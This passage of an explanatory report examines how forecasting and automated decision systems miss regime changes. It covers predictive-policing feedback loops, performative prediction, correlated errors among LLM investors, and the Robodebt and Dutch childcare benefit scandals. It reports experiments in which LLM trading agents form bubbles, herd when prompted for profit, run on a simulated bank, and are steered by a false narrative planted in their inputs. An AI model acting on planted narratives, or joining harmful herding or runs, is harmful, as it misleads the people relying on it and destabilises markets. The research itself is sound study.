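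Once A gets only 1% of the visits, a regime change there is almost impossible to detect. Over 1,000 days the officer goes to A ten times and finds about one crime, or about two if crime there doubles.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding crime records in proportion to patrols. If 90% of visits go to A, the police discard each record from A with a probability of 90% and each record from B with a probability of 10%. With a crime rate of 10% in both areas, 1,000 days of patrols produce 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. Discarding leaves about nine in each, which correctly shows that the crime rates are equal.

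The correction removes the bias but can't supply information that nobody collected. With a 99-to-1 split, it would leave about two records from 1,000 days, far too few to show whether crime had moved. So the police would still need to send some patrols where they expect little crime, much as the lender needs to approve some applicants at random.

In a test of the correction on two areas of Oakland, the right split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%. The uncorrected urn model ended up sending every patrol to the busier area, while the corrected model settled near the right split. PredPol's algorithm, run in place of the urn, gave forecasts that varied wildly between runs. The same correction brought them close to the right split, though they remained noisy.

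Crimes that residents report can also limit the feedback loop, because residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the distortion completely, but by their formula the remaining error can be small. Without reports, area A would end up with no patrols when its crime rate is 10% and the other area's is 11%. If reports and discoveries count equally, it ends up with 46.4% of patrols, close to its correct share of 47.6%.

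That calculation assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá and found that models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) models crime in the city using reporting rates from a survey by the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce. The survey is an independent signal because its results don't depend on where the police patrol.

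How far the Oakland result applies to PredPol in use is disputed. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use the company's actual predictions. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, where officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas. A random draw decided whether the map came from an algorithm or from a human analyst. The algorithm chose its areas using reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.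 Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but more crime occurred there too, and arrests per crime were no higher.

The trial is fair evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, but weaker evidence about feedback loops. It lasted between five and eight months in each division and did not track whether patrols became more concentrated over time. If both maps were equally biased, the comparison would show no difference, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased overall. According to the R Street Institute, several of the people who wrote the original report on the trial also held a financial stake in PredPol.

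*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with simpler maps of past crime hot spots, using Baltimore crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols. PredPol was generally more accurate and spread patrols more fairly, but its fairness declined faster. Patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods in every scenario with PredPol, compared with 75% of scenarios for maps of recent crime and 37.5% for maps that used a longer history. With records of all crime types, patrols mostly drifted towards white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and the data.

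The loop was also less persistent in the Baltimore simulation than in the urn model. When reported crime rose somewhere new, simulated patrols gradually followed it and the bias temporarily shrank, then built up again around the new hot spot. This suggests that a system can detect a change if enough of its data come from people it doesn't direct. But this was a simulation, and showing how strong the loop is in practice would require long-term records from a police force that uses such software.

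### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative and gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank does get repayment data, but the data partly reflect its own forecast.

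Consider a video site that predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Suppose that

minutes watched = a + 0.5 × forecast

where a is the video's own appeal and the rest comes from promotion. If a = 10, a forecast of 20 comes exactly true, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Now tastes change and a falls to 6. The old forecast of 20 still earns the video a prominent place, so people watch for 16 minutes. The site retrains and forecasts 16, and people watch for 14. The next figures are 13 and 12.5, on the way to 12. Each round closes half of the remaining gap, because the previous forecast still props up the outcome.

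The strength of this effect, b, determines how visible the change is. In each row of the table, a falls from 10 to 6 and the forecast eventually falls by 40%.

| b | Stable forecast before and after | First outcome after the change | Shortfall from the forecast | Retrainings to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7, then 4 | 2.7 | 60% | 4 |
| 0 | 10, then 6 | 6 | 40% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20, then 12 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
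| 0.9 | 100, then 60 | 96 | 4% | 22 |

With b = 0.9, the first sign of a 40% fall is a 4% shortfall, which staff could easily mistake for noise. If the site retrains monthly, closing most of the gap takes nearly two years. A negative b means that a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there. The first error is then larger than the change itself.

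Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. A model is optimal if it has the lowest possible error once its own influence on the data counts. These can differ. In a version of their coin example, the probability of heads depends partly on the forecast:

probability of heads = 0.5 + μ + εθ, and forecast = 0.5 + θ

The model learns the number θ, μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the forecast's influence on the coin. The stable θ is μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ / (1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model forecasts heads 75% of the time, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, because its forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the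 forecasting error is as low as possible. A bank could also reduce its error by making its borrowers' defaults more predictable, without benefiting the borrowers.

### Which loops correct themselves

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

In this condition, ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. γ is the least curvature of the error around its minimum, so a high γ means the data determine the best model precisely. β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the video site, with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

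When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app tells everyone whether a small beach will be crowded, and they all stay away when it predicts a crowd and go when it predicts an empty beach. If the app is retrained on each day's result, it alternates between the two forecasts and is wrong every time. When the self-fulfilling effect is strong, the forecast keeps growing instead. If b = 1 and a = 10, the video site's forecast rises by 10 at every retraining until something outside the equation stops it, such as the number of hours in a day.

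Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that even strong loops are manageable as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. One remedy is to penalise large forecasts during training. With a = 10 and b = 1.2, a suitable penalty makes the forecast settle at 12.5 when the actual outcome is 25. The forecast is too low, but if promotion is equally strong for every video, the forecasts still rank the videos correctly, which may be enough for a feed.

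Hardt also shows how to reach the stable forecast without approaching it slowly. After the fall in a, the site's forecasts were 20, 16 and 14. The second change is half the first, so b is 0.5. That gives a = 16 − 0.5 × 20 = 6, and a stable forecast of 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12. The site can switch to 12 after two retrainings.

The shortcut works only if a and b stay constant while the site takes these readings, so it is unreliable during a gradual regime change. Suppose a falls to 8 before the first retraining and to 6 before the second. The forecasts are then 20, 18 and 15, and the same calculation gives b = 1.5 and a stable forecast of 24. The site's forecast would be twice the correct figure of 12, just as the video was losing its appeal. Ordinary retraining would be slower but would at least lower the forecast.

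Hardt's results also assume that the model never removes any type of case from the data entirely. The lender at the start of this section breaks that assumption when it refuses a whole group. However often it retrains, its estimate stays at 80% instead of moving towards 92%, because it sees no outcomes for the people it refuses.

When effects are strong and lack such structure, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist or may be impractically hard to compute. It offers a weaker guarantee for algorithms that keep updating and do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have. Stability guarantees are of limited use for noticing change, though, because a stable forecast can be accurate largely because it influences the outcome it predicts.

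Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, is a case of a company contaminating its own data. It missed the 2009 pandemic and overestimated flu from 2011 to 2014. As Lum and Isaac recount, many people blame the overestimates on Google's search suggestions, which began offering flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. The system counted those searches as signs of flu. The suggestions didn't change how many people had flu, so the cases doctors reported still showed that the estimates were too high.

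## Do similar AI investors make markets slower to see a turn?

Doctors' reports provided an outside check on Google's flu estimates. In a financial market, other traders provide this kind of check. If one investor overestimates a company's value, others who disagree can sell its shares. But if most traders rely on models that make the same errors, a price can stay wrong because too few of them disagree with it.

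### How many opinions a price contains

A market price can be more accurate than individual traders' estimates, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose 100 traders each estimate what a share is worth, with a typical error of $20, and the price is the average of their estimates. If their errors are independent, the price has a typical error of $20 / √100 = $2. If the traders tend to err in the same direction, averaging helps much less.

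The correlation r measures how closely two traders' errors move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (in step). If σ is each trader's typical error and every pair of traders has the same r, the average of n estimates has a squared typical error of

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent traders it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

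n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, 100 traders count as about 2. With r = 0.1, they count as about 9.

| Correlation r | 10 traders | 100 traders | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The upper limit is 1 / r, so adding more traders of the same kind soon stops helping.

Suppose bad news lowers the share's true worth by $10. With independent errors, the fall is five times the price's typical error and stands out at once. With r = 0.1 the typical error is $6.60, and with r = 0.5 it is $14, which is more than the fall. If traders made fresh errors every day, the rough CUSUM formula given earlier would give a detection delay of about 6 days for r = 0.1 and 28 days for r = 0.5, with one false alarm per 1,000 days. But errors that come from shared training may be much the same every day,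 in which case waiting longer doesn't make the fall easier to detect.

In real markets, traders with more money have more influence on prices, and anyone who notices a shared mistake can profit by betting against it. This limits how long similar AI investors can keep a price wrong, but a trader who bets against them needs enough money to move the price and enough patience to wait until it does. Some investors who bet against American mortgage bonds in 2005 had to keep paying for about two years before they made money.

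### Why firms might all choose the same model

Competing firms may all adopt the same algorithm even though they would be better off if none of them did. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using the example of employers ranking job applicants. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet produce lower overall welfare than noisy, independent evaluators would.

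A small example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's own recruiters rank the good applicant top 60% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to come second or third. A firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

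| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good applicant, down from 44% when both used recruiters. The chance falls because the second firm becomes less likely to pick the good applicant after the first firm overlooks that person. A separate team of recruiters at the second firm would do so 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a second firm using the same faulty ranking.

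The loss isn't inevitable, because both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm if it were right more than 76% of the time. Financial markets also weaken the incentive to use the same model, since an investor who agrees with everyone else pays a price that already reflects the shared view.

Investors have crowded into similar strategies before. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites August 2007, when funds that picked shares with quantitative models held similar positions and sold them at the same time. Each fund's sales lowered the value of the others' holdings, which pressured them to sell too. The price falls had little to do with the companies' prospects, so shared models can also produce false signs of a turn.

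### How similar AI models' errors are

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Llama model bet on questions with two possible answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so they counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. Raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 didn't help. The correlation across four different model families was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters count as about 2.2 independent ones.

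Part of the similarity came from a training step that steers models towards answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, this step raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, but also the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. Ten copies would be equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before the step and 1.3 after it. The later version is still the better choice for an investor who wants one good adviser. The quiz questions were about common misconceptions, which may make models err together more often than they would on market news.

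*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined real forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares that correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research.

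That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro calculates the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no bias in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If all models get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, they will often agree without depending on one another.

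Difficulty alone is a weaker explanation for models choosing the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 LLMs and found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). Random choice among three wrong options would give 33% agreement, though one wrong option may be more tempting than the others.

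Ross and colleagues also measured similarity in trading decisions. Seven LLMs each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each trade that the gap explained and compared the remainders, which were more strongly correlated between more capable models. About half of the total variation was shared, so by the formula above, any number of such traders is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

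Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, regulators could learn little about shared errors from the supplier concentration that the British survey measured. But the analysis used only seven models, compared in 21 pairs, so a few unusual models could have a large effect on the result. The remainders also weren't necessarily errors, because they would include a sensible response to an analyst's report.

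People may still supply an independent signal if they don't copy the models. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched. Human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but their movement towards the true outcome accounted for this. The test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than an ordinary investor would have to copy them.

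### Traders who ignore the crowd

Traders can end up on the same side by making similar errors or by copying each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested copying by repeating an experiment that 32 finance professionals in London had taken part in years earlier. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader could see the earlier trades and had a private signal, white or blue, that pointed to the right value 70% of the time. Before each turn, traders said what they would do if their signal was white and what they would do if it was blue.

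In one version, the price responded fully to each trade. It started at 50 and rose to 70 after one purchase and 84 after two. A trader who then got a bad signal should value the asset at 70, below the price of 84, and sell. Traders in this version always do best by following their own signals.

In the other version, the price responded slowly because the formula that set it treated most trades as random. Two purchases raised it only to 58. The traders knew that those purchases probably reflected real information, so even a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at about 69 and buy, which means following the crowd can be profitable in this version.

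| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their signal, responsive price | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their signal, slow price | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, responsive price | 19% | 9% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, slow price | 12% | 0% |

In a cascade, traders make the same trade regardless of the signal. Hansen and Lee put the rate of cascades among humans at around 20%, although it was lower with the slow price. In all of the AI agents' cascades, the agents traded against the crowd rather than herding.

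The agents' written reasoning suggests why. In nearly two-thirds of decisions, they ignored what others had done and valued the asset from their own signal, at 70 if it was good and 30 if it was bad. In one session, after a run of sales, two agents were ready to buy at 15.52 whichever signal they got. One explained that the asset was worth 30 even with a bad signal, but taking the price into account, it was then worth about 7. With the slow price, following the crowd would have been profitable in 37% of decisions, but the agents never did it.

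This makes them less likely to inflate a bubble by copying, but it could also make them late to notice a turn. An investor often first learns of trouble at a company when someone better informed sells. Agents like these would react quickly to their own evidence and slowly to evidence from other people's trades.

The result changed once the prompt told agents when following the crowd would be profitable. Hansen and Lee tested this because they expected firms to tune their systems for profit. With the slow price, agents then herded in 47% of decisions, out of the 82% in which herding would have been profitable. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. Telling an agent only to act like a professional who maximises profits had made little difference. A bank that trains its system on the results of its trades might unintentionally teach it to herd.

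The experiment tests herding, and Hansen and Lee say it does not cover monoculture. A computer drew a separate signal for each trader, so their information was independent. Outside the laboratory, two funds that give the same news to the same model may get the same signal. They would then make the same trade without copying each other, and by the experiment's measure both would be following their own information.

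The models are also out of date (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro), and their results differed widely. With the responsive price, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less often than the professionals, mainly because they often chose not to trade on one of the two signals.

In one variation, the instructions defined red as good news and green as bad, but the agents still traded the wrong way on both signals in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 did so every time. A regime change can reverse the meaning of familiar news in the same way. Strong employment figures are usually a sign of good times for companies, but in 2022 investors often sold shares after them because they expected higher interest rates. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, coped well with the reversed colours, so newer models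 may have less trouble with such reversals.

### Bubbles in simulated markets

Two other experiments used nearly identical markets to test whether AI traders create bubbles. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period, cash earns 5%, and the experimenter buys back every share for 14 at the end. The average dividend is 0.7, so the share is worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. Groups of people in this kind of market often push the price far above 14.

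In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), prices in markets of 20 identical AI agents mostly stayed much closer to 14 than in human markets. The typical gap from 14 (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. For the average price in 19 human markets, it was about 21. One of three further markets that mixed six models produced a noticeable bubble, so mixing models does not guarantee a stable price.

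Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 newer models, with less reassuring results. Their agents based forecasts heavily on recent price changes, and bubbles formed. During bubbles, the agents wrote in their notes that they planned to profit from the rising prices. They also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, a well-known habit of human investors. Changing the prompt could make the bubbles larger or smaller.

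The two results conflict less than they seem to. Henning and colleagues mainly compared AI markets with human ones, and a small bubble looks rational next to a larger human one. Ouyang and Sui asked whether AI agents show the same habits as people, which the agents can do even if their bubbles are smaller. Both studies found human-like patterns in at least some models.

The share's underlying value never changed in either experiment, so neither tested how traders respond to a regime change. But Ouyang and Sui found habits that would matter at a turn. A forecaster who projects recent gains forward will be most wrong just after a peak, and investors who hold on to falling shares delay the fall in price. However, the agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do. Human investors often change their minds without changing their holdings, because of trading costs or inattention.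 AI investors may therefore recognise a turn late but sell quickly once they do.

### Markets whose value does change

Ross and colleagues built a market with two regime changes. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. AI agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As AI agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With AI agents alone, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

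So a market of identical traders can respond well to a change. But each agent received a noisy estimate of the true value, so it didn't have to work out that anything had changed. Random traders are also a weak comparison, because they ignore value. A more informative test would compare the AI agents with people, or with a mixture of people and AI.

The researchers then gave all the agents the same false narrative. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to use a lower figure. With AI agents alone, the average gap was now five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

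The narrative could hide a rise completely. If the true value rises from 100 to 120, an agent that believes the estimate is 25% to 30% too high will put the value at about 92 to 96. If the price is still near 100, the agent sells when it should buy. A fall to 90 would look like a fall to about 70. So a shared pessimistic narrative should make agents miss an upturn but react quickly to a downturn, and then keep selling too long.

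These agents were following explicit instructions to distrust the estimate, and people who heard the same advice every round might have followed it too. The design also gave every agent the same error. The experiment is good evidence that a shared source of information can undo the benefit of capable traders, but it doesn't show how often real news would mislead AI investors this badly.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real turning points by testing two published LLM trading strategies, FinMem and FinAgent, on historical prices. Its testing system, FINSABER, covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including some that were later delisted. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones, where they made heavy losses.

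Earlier tests had given better results, partly because they were short and covered few shares. FinMem reportedly gained 62% on Tesla over six months in 2022 and 2023. In FINSABER's repeat of the test, it gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another, while holding the shares would have lost 20%. On randomly chosen shares over the long period, FinAgent earned 4.5% a year and FinMem lost 0.1%, while buying and holding earned 6.7%. On shares that had recently performed well, FinAgent earned 14%, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but took on more risk for each unit of return.

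Investors who notice turns late would tend to be cautious in rising markets and bold in falling ones, because they would stay cautious after a recovery had begun and confident after a decline had begun. But a strategy that misjudged risk all the time could produce the same averages. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how long each strategy took to change its position after a peak or a trough.

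The training data for the models behind these strategies probably covered many of the events, which should have made the turns easier to recognise. That makes the poor results stronger evidence. However, they come from two older strategies that traded one share at a time, and a newer agent with better risk controls could do much better.

### Sudden turns and runs

AI investors could also make a turn happen too fast. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it responds quickly to shocks. If other investors are about to sell in a crisis, it pays to sell before them. An AI system that can decide to sell within seconds leaves little time for anyone to check whether the original shock was serious.

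*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated this decision. Fifteen AI agents had deposits in a bank that would survive if they left their money there. When agents withdrew, the bank had to sell assets at a discount, which made it weaker for those who stayed. Across seven models, 77% of the simulated banks failed. In a similar set-up with eight lenders who could renew a loan or demand repayment, 83% of borrowers defaulted.

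The agents had no instructions to cause a failure and couldn't communicate. The researchers chose conditions in which a failure was possible but avoidable, so the 77% doesn't predict how often real banks would fail. They also had no human group for comparison, and people can run on a bank without AI, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did in March 2023 when they asked for more than $40 billion in one day. But the simulation suggests that capable agents don't reliably avoid a run that harms all of them.

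Supervisors consider this shared behaviour a plausible risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, warned in 2024 that widespread AI use could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated, as Hansen and Lee summarise. A December 2025 report from scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, cited by Ross and colleagues, adds that such behaviour may be harder to supervise. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, and it returned to the subject in November 2026. These warnings concern the future, since the British survey found few AI agents with broad autonomy.

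Similar investors can make a market react both late and suddenly. Suppose a company's prospects worsen every week, and each of 100 investors sells after a set number of bad weeks. If that number is spread evenly from 1 to 20, five investors sell each week and the price starts to slip in the first week. If all 100 use a model that sells after ten bad weeks, nobody sells for nine weeks and then everyone sells at once. The average investor sells at about the same time in both cases, but the others can see an early fall in the price only if some investors sell sooner.

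If a better model gave every investor a shared limit of three weeks, the average investor would sell more than seven weeks sooner than in the varied group. But the first sale would come two weeks later, because a few people in the varied group sold at the earliest sign. Other investors often learn of a turn from such people, many of whom are wrong most of the time.

No experiment described here has compared similar and varied AI investors in a market where they must discover a change for themselves. Similar AI investors will most likely respond quickly to a turn that appears plainly in the data they all receive, such as a cut in interest rates or a profit warning. They are more likely to be late when the early evidence is ambiguous and contradicts a narrative that is common in their training data and the news. Missed mortgage payments in America were already rising in 2006, for instance,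 but an investor who believed that house prices do not fall everywhere at once could treat them as a local problem. A model trained on the financial commentary of the time would probably have given all its users that explanation.

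## What happens when government agencies automate decisions?

Someone who thinks a benefits agency is wrong can only complain, appeal or go to court. They can't bet against the agency as an investor can bet against the market, and no rival agency wins customers when it makes a mistake. Whether the agency notices its error therefore depends largely on what officials do with complaints and rulings.

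Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of automated government decision-making, though it used no AI. A computer applied one fixed rule to income records, and the rule was wrong from the first day. The scheme still shows what can happen to warnings once software makes the first decision in every case.

### Robodebt

Australia pays income support fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The Department of Human Services wanted to use tax office figures to find people who had under-reported, but those figures covered whole years. The department's software divided each person's annual pay by 26 and compared the average with what the person had reported, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove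 that the reported figures were right. Anyone who failed received a demand for money.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits in the other 13. She reports everything correctly. The software averages her annual pay of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

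1. While out of work she had no earnings, so she was entitled to A$500 a fortnight and received it.
2. With earnings of A$1,000, the benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.
3. The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all.

She owes nothing. But a colleague who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it in the 13 fortnights when he claimed benefits, would owe A$5,850. Their annual totals are identical, so no one could tell the honest claimant from the dishonest one using the tax data alone.

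Steady pay was an especially poor assumption for people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report on the scheme, noted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. This was the kind of work that made averaging fail. Students' earnings are also uneven, and the tax year doesn't match the academic year. More recent data would not have helped, because the rule would still have assumed steady pay.

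Before Robodebt, officials often asked employers for pay records when the figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records themselves, for pay going back to 2010–11. In 2016 someone might need payslips from a café job six years earlier. If she couldn't find them, the scheme used the averaged figure.

The department could then mistake its own output for evidence, counting every unanswered letter as another detected overpayment. Later internal legal advice seems to have rested on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called this an "extraordinary assumption" (as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group). When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion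 from about 433,000 people.

### Why the warnings failed

Lawyers identified the central problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 they advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the legal magazine LSJ. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, went ahead with the proposal. A Cabinet committee approved it in March 2015 based on a submission that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the submission was being prepared.

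Some people who received the letters appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the scheme's architects, told parliament that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Human Services rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging. The cases would have become public if either department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Neither did, so a ruling helped the person who had brought the case but didn't change the rule.

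This also made the error rate look low. If one person in 100 appeals and every appeal succeeds, the department's records show that it got 1% of debts wrong. The same flaw may affect most of the other 99, but nobody has examined their cases.

Staff also warned their managers. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in early 2017 that the system was raising debts people did not owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive" consultation with frontline staff and a process for managers to respond to what staff report. It also recommended that senior staff spend some time serving the public.

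Public criticism had grown so strong by the end of 2016 that the department paused the scheme in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The scheme then resumed. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission reported that she did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January. When the Ombudsman did receive the advice, it came with the false explanation that it concerned a different proposal and that the scheme had since changed.

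The Ombudsman was formally independent, but he relied on what the departments told him when he concluded that the scheme was lawful, so his conclusion was not independent evidence. It may have done more harm than no investigation would have, because the departments could now cite it as the finding of an outside body.

Litigation stopped the scheme. In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government could drop an individual debt, as it had before, but it now had to decide whether it could defend averaging in court. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, almost five years after the first legal advice, and later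 cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

It is debatable how much of the delay automation caused. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, claims that the automated system insulated the Cabinet from the effects of its policy, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. The first claim fits the record poorly, because complaints were widely reported within two years of the pilot, and it was officials who kept the decisive facts from Cabinet and the Ombudsman. The second is more plausible. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously reviewed in a year. Staff who had to ring each employer would have worked far more slowly, and many would have seen payslips that contradicted the average.

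The way ministers talked about welfare also helped to protect the rule. They had long described it as a contest between taxpayers and recipients, although the evidence before the Royal Commission was that fraud was tiny, according to a summary by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. An official who expects widespread cheating will find hundreds of thousands of debts believable, rather than take the number as a sign that the software is broken.

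### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had a similar scandal that did involve a learned model. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked claims afterwards. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications that the authority had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

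The score determined who came under scrutiny, and officials decided what followed, including whether to cancel a benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials saw a high score but no explanation of what had caused it. Niu argues that the label created a presumption of guilt that parents found practically impossible to overcome, even though officials had the authority to clear them.

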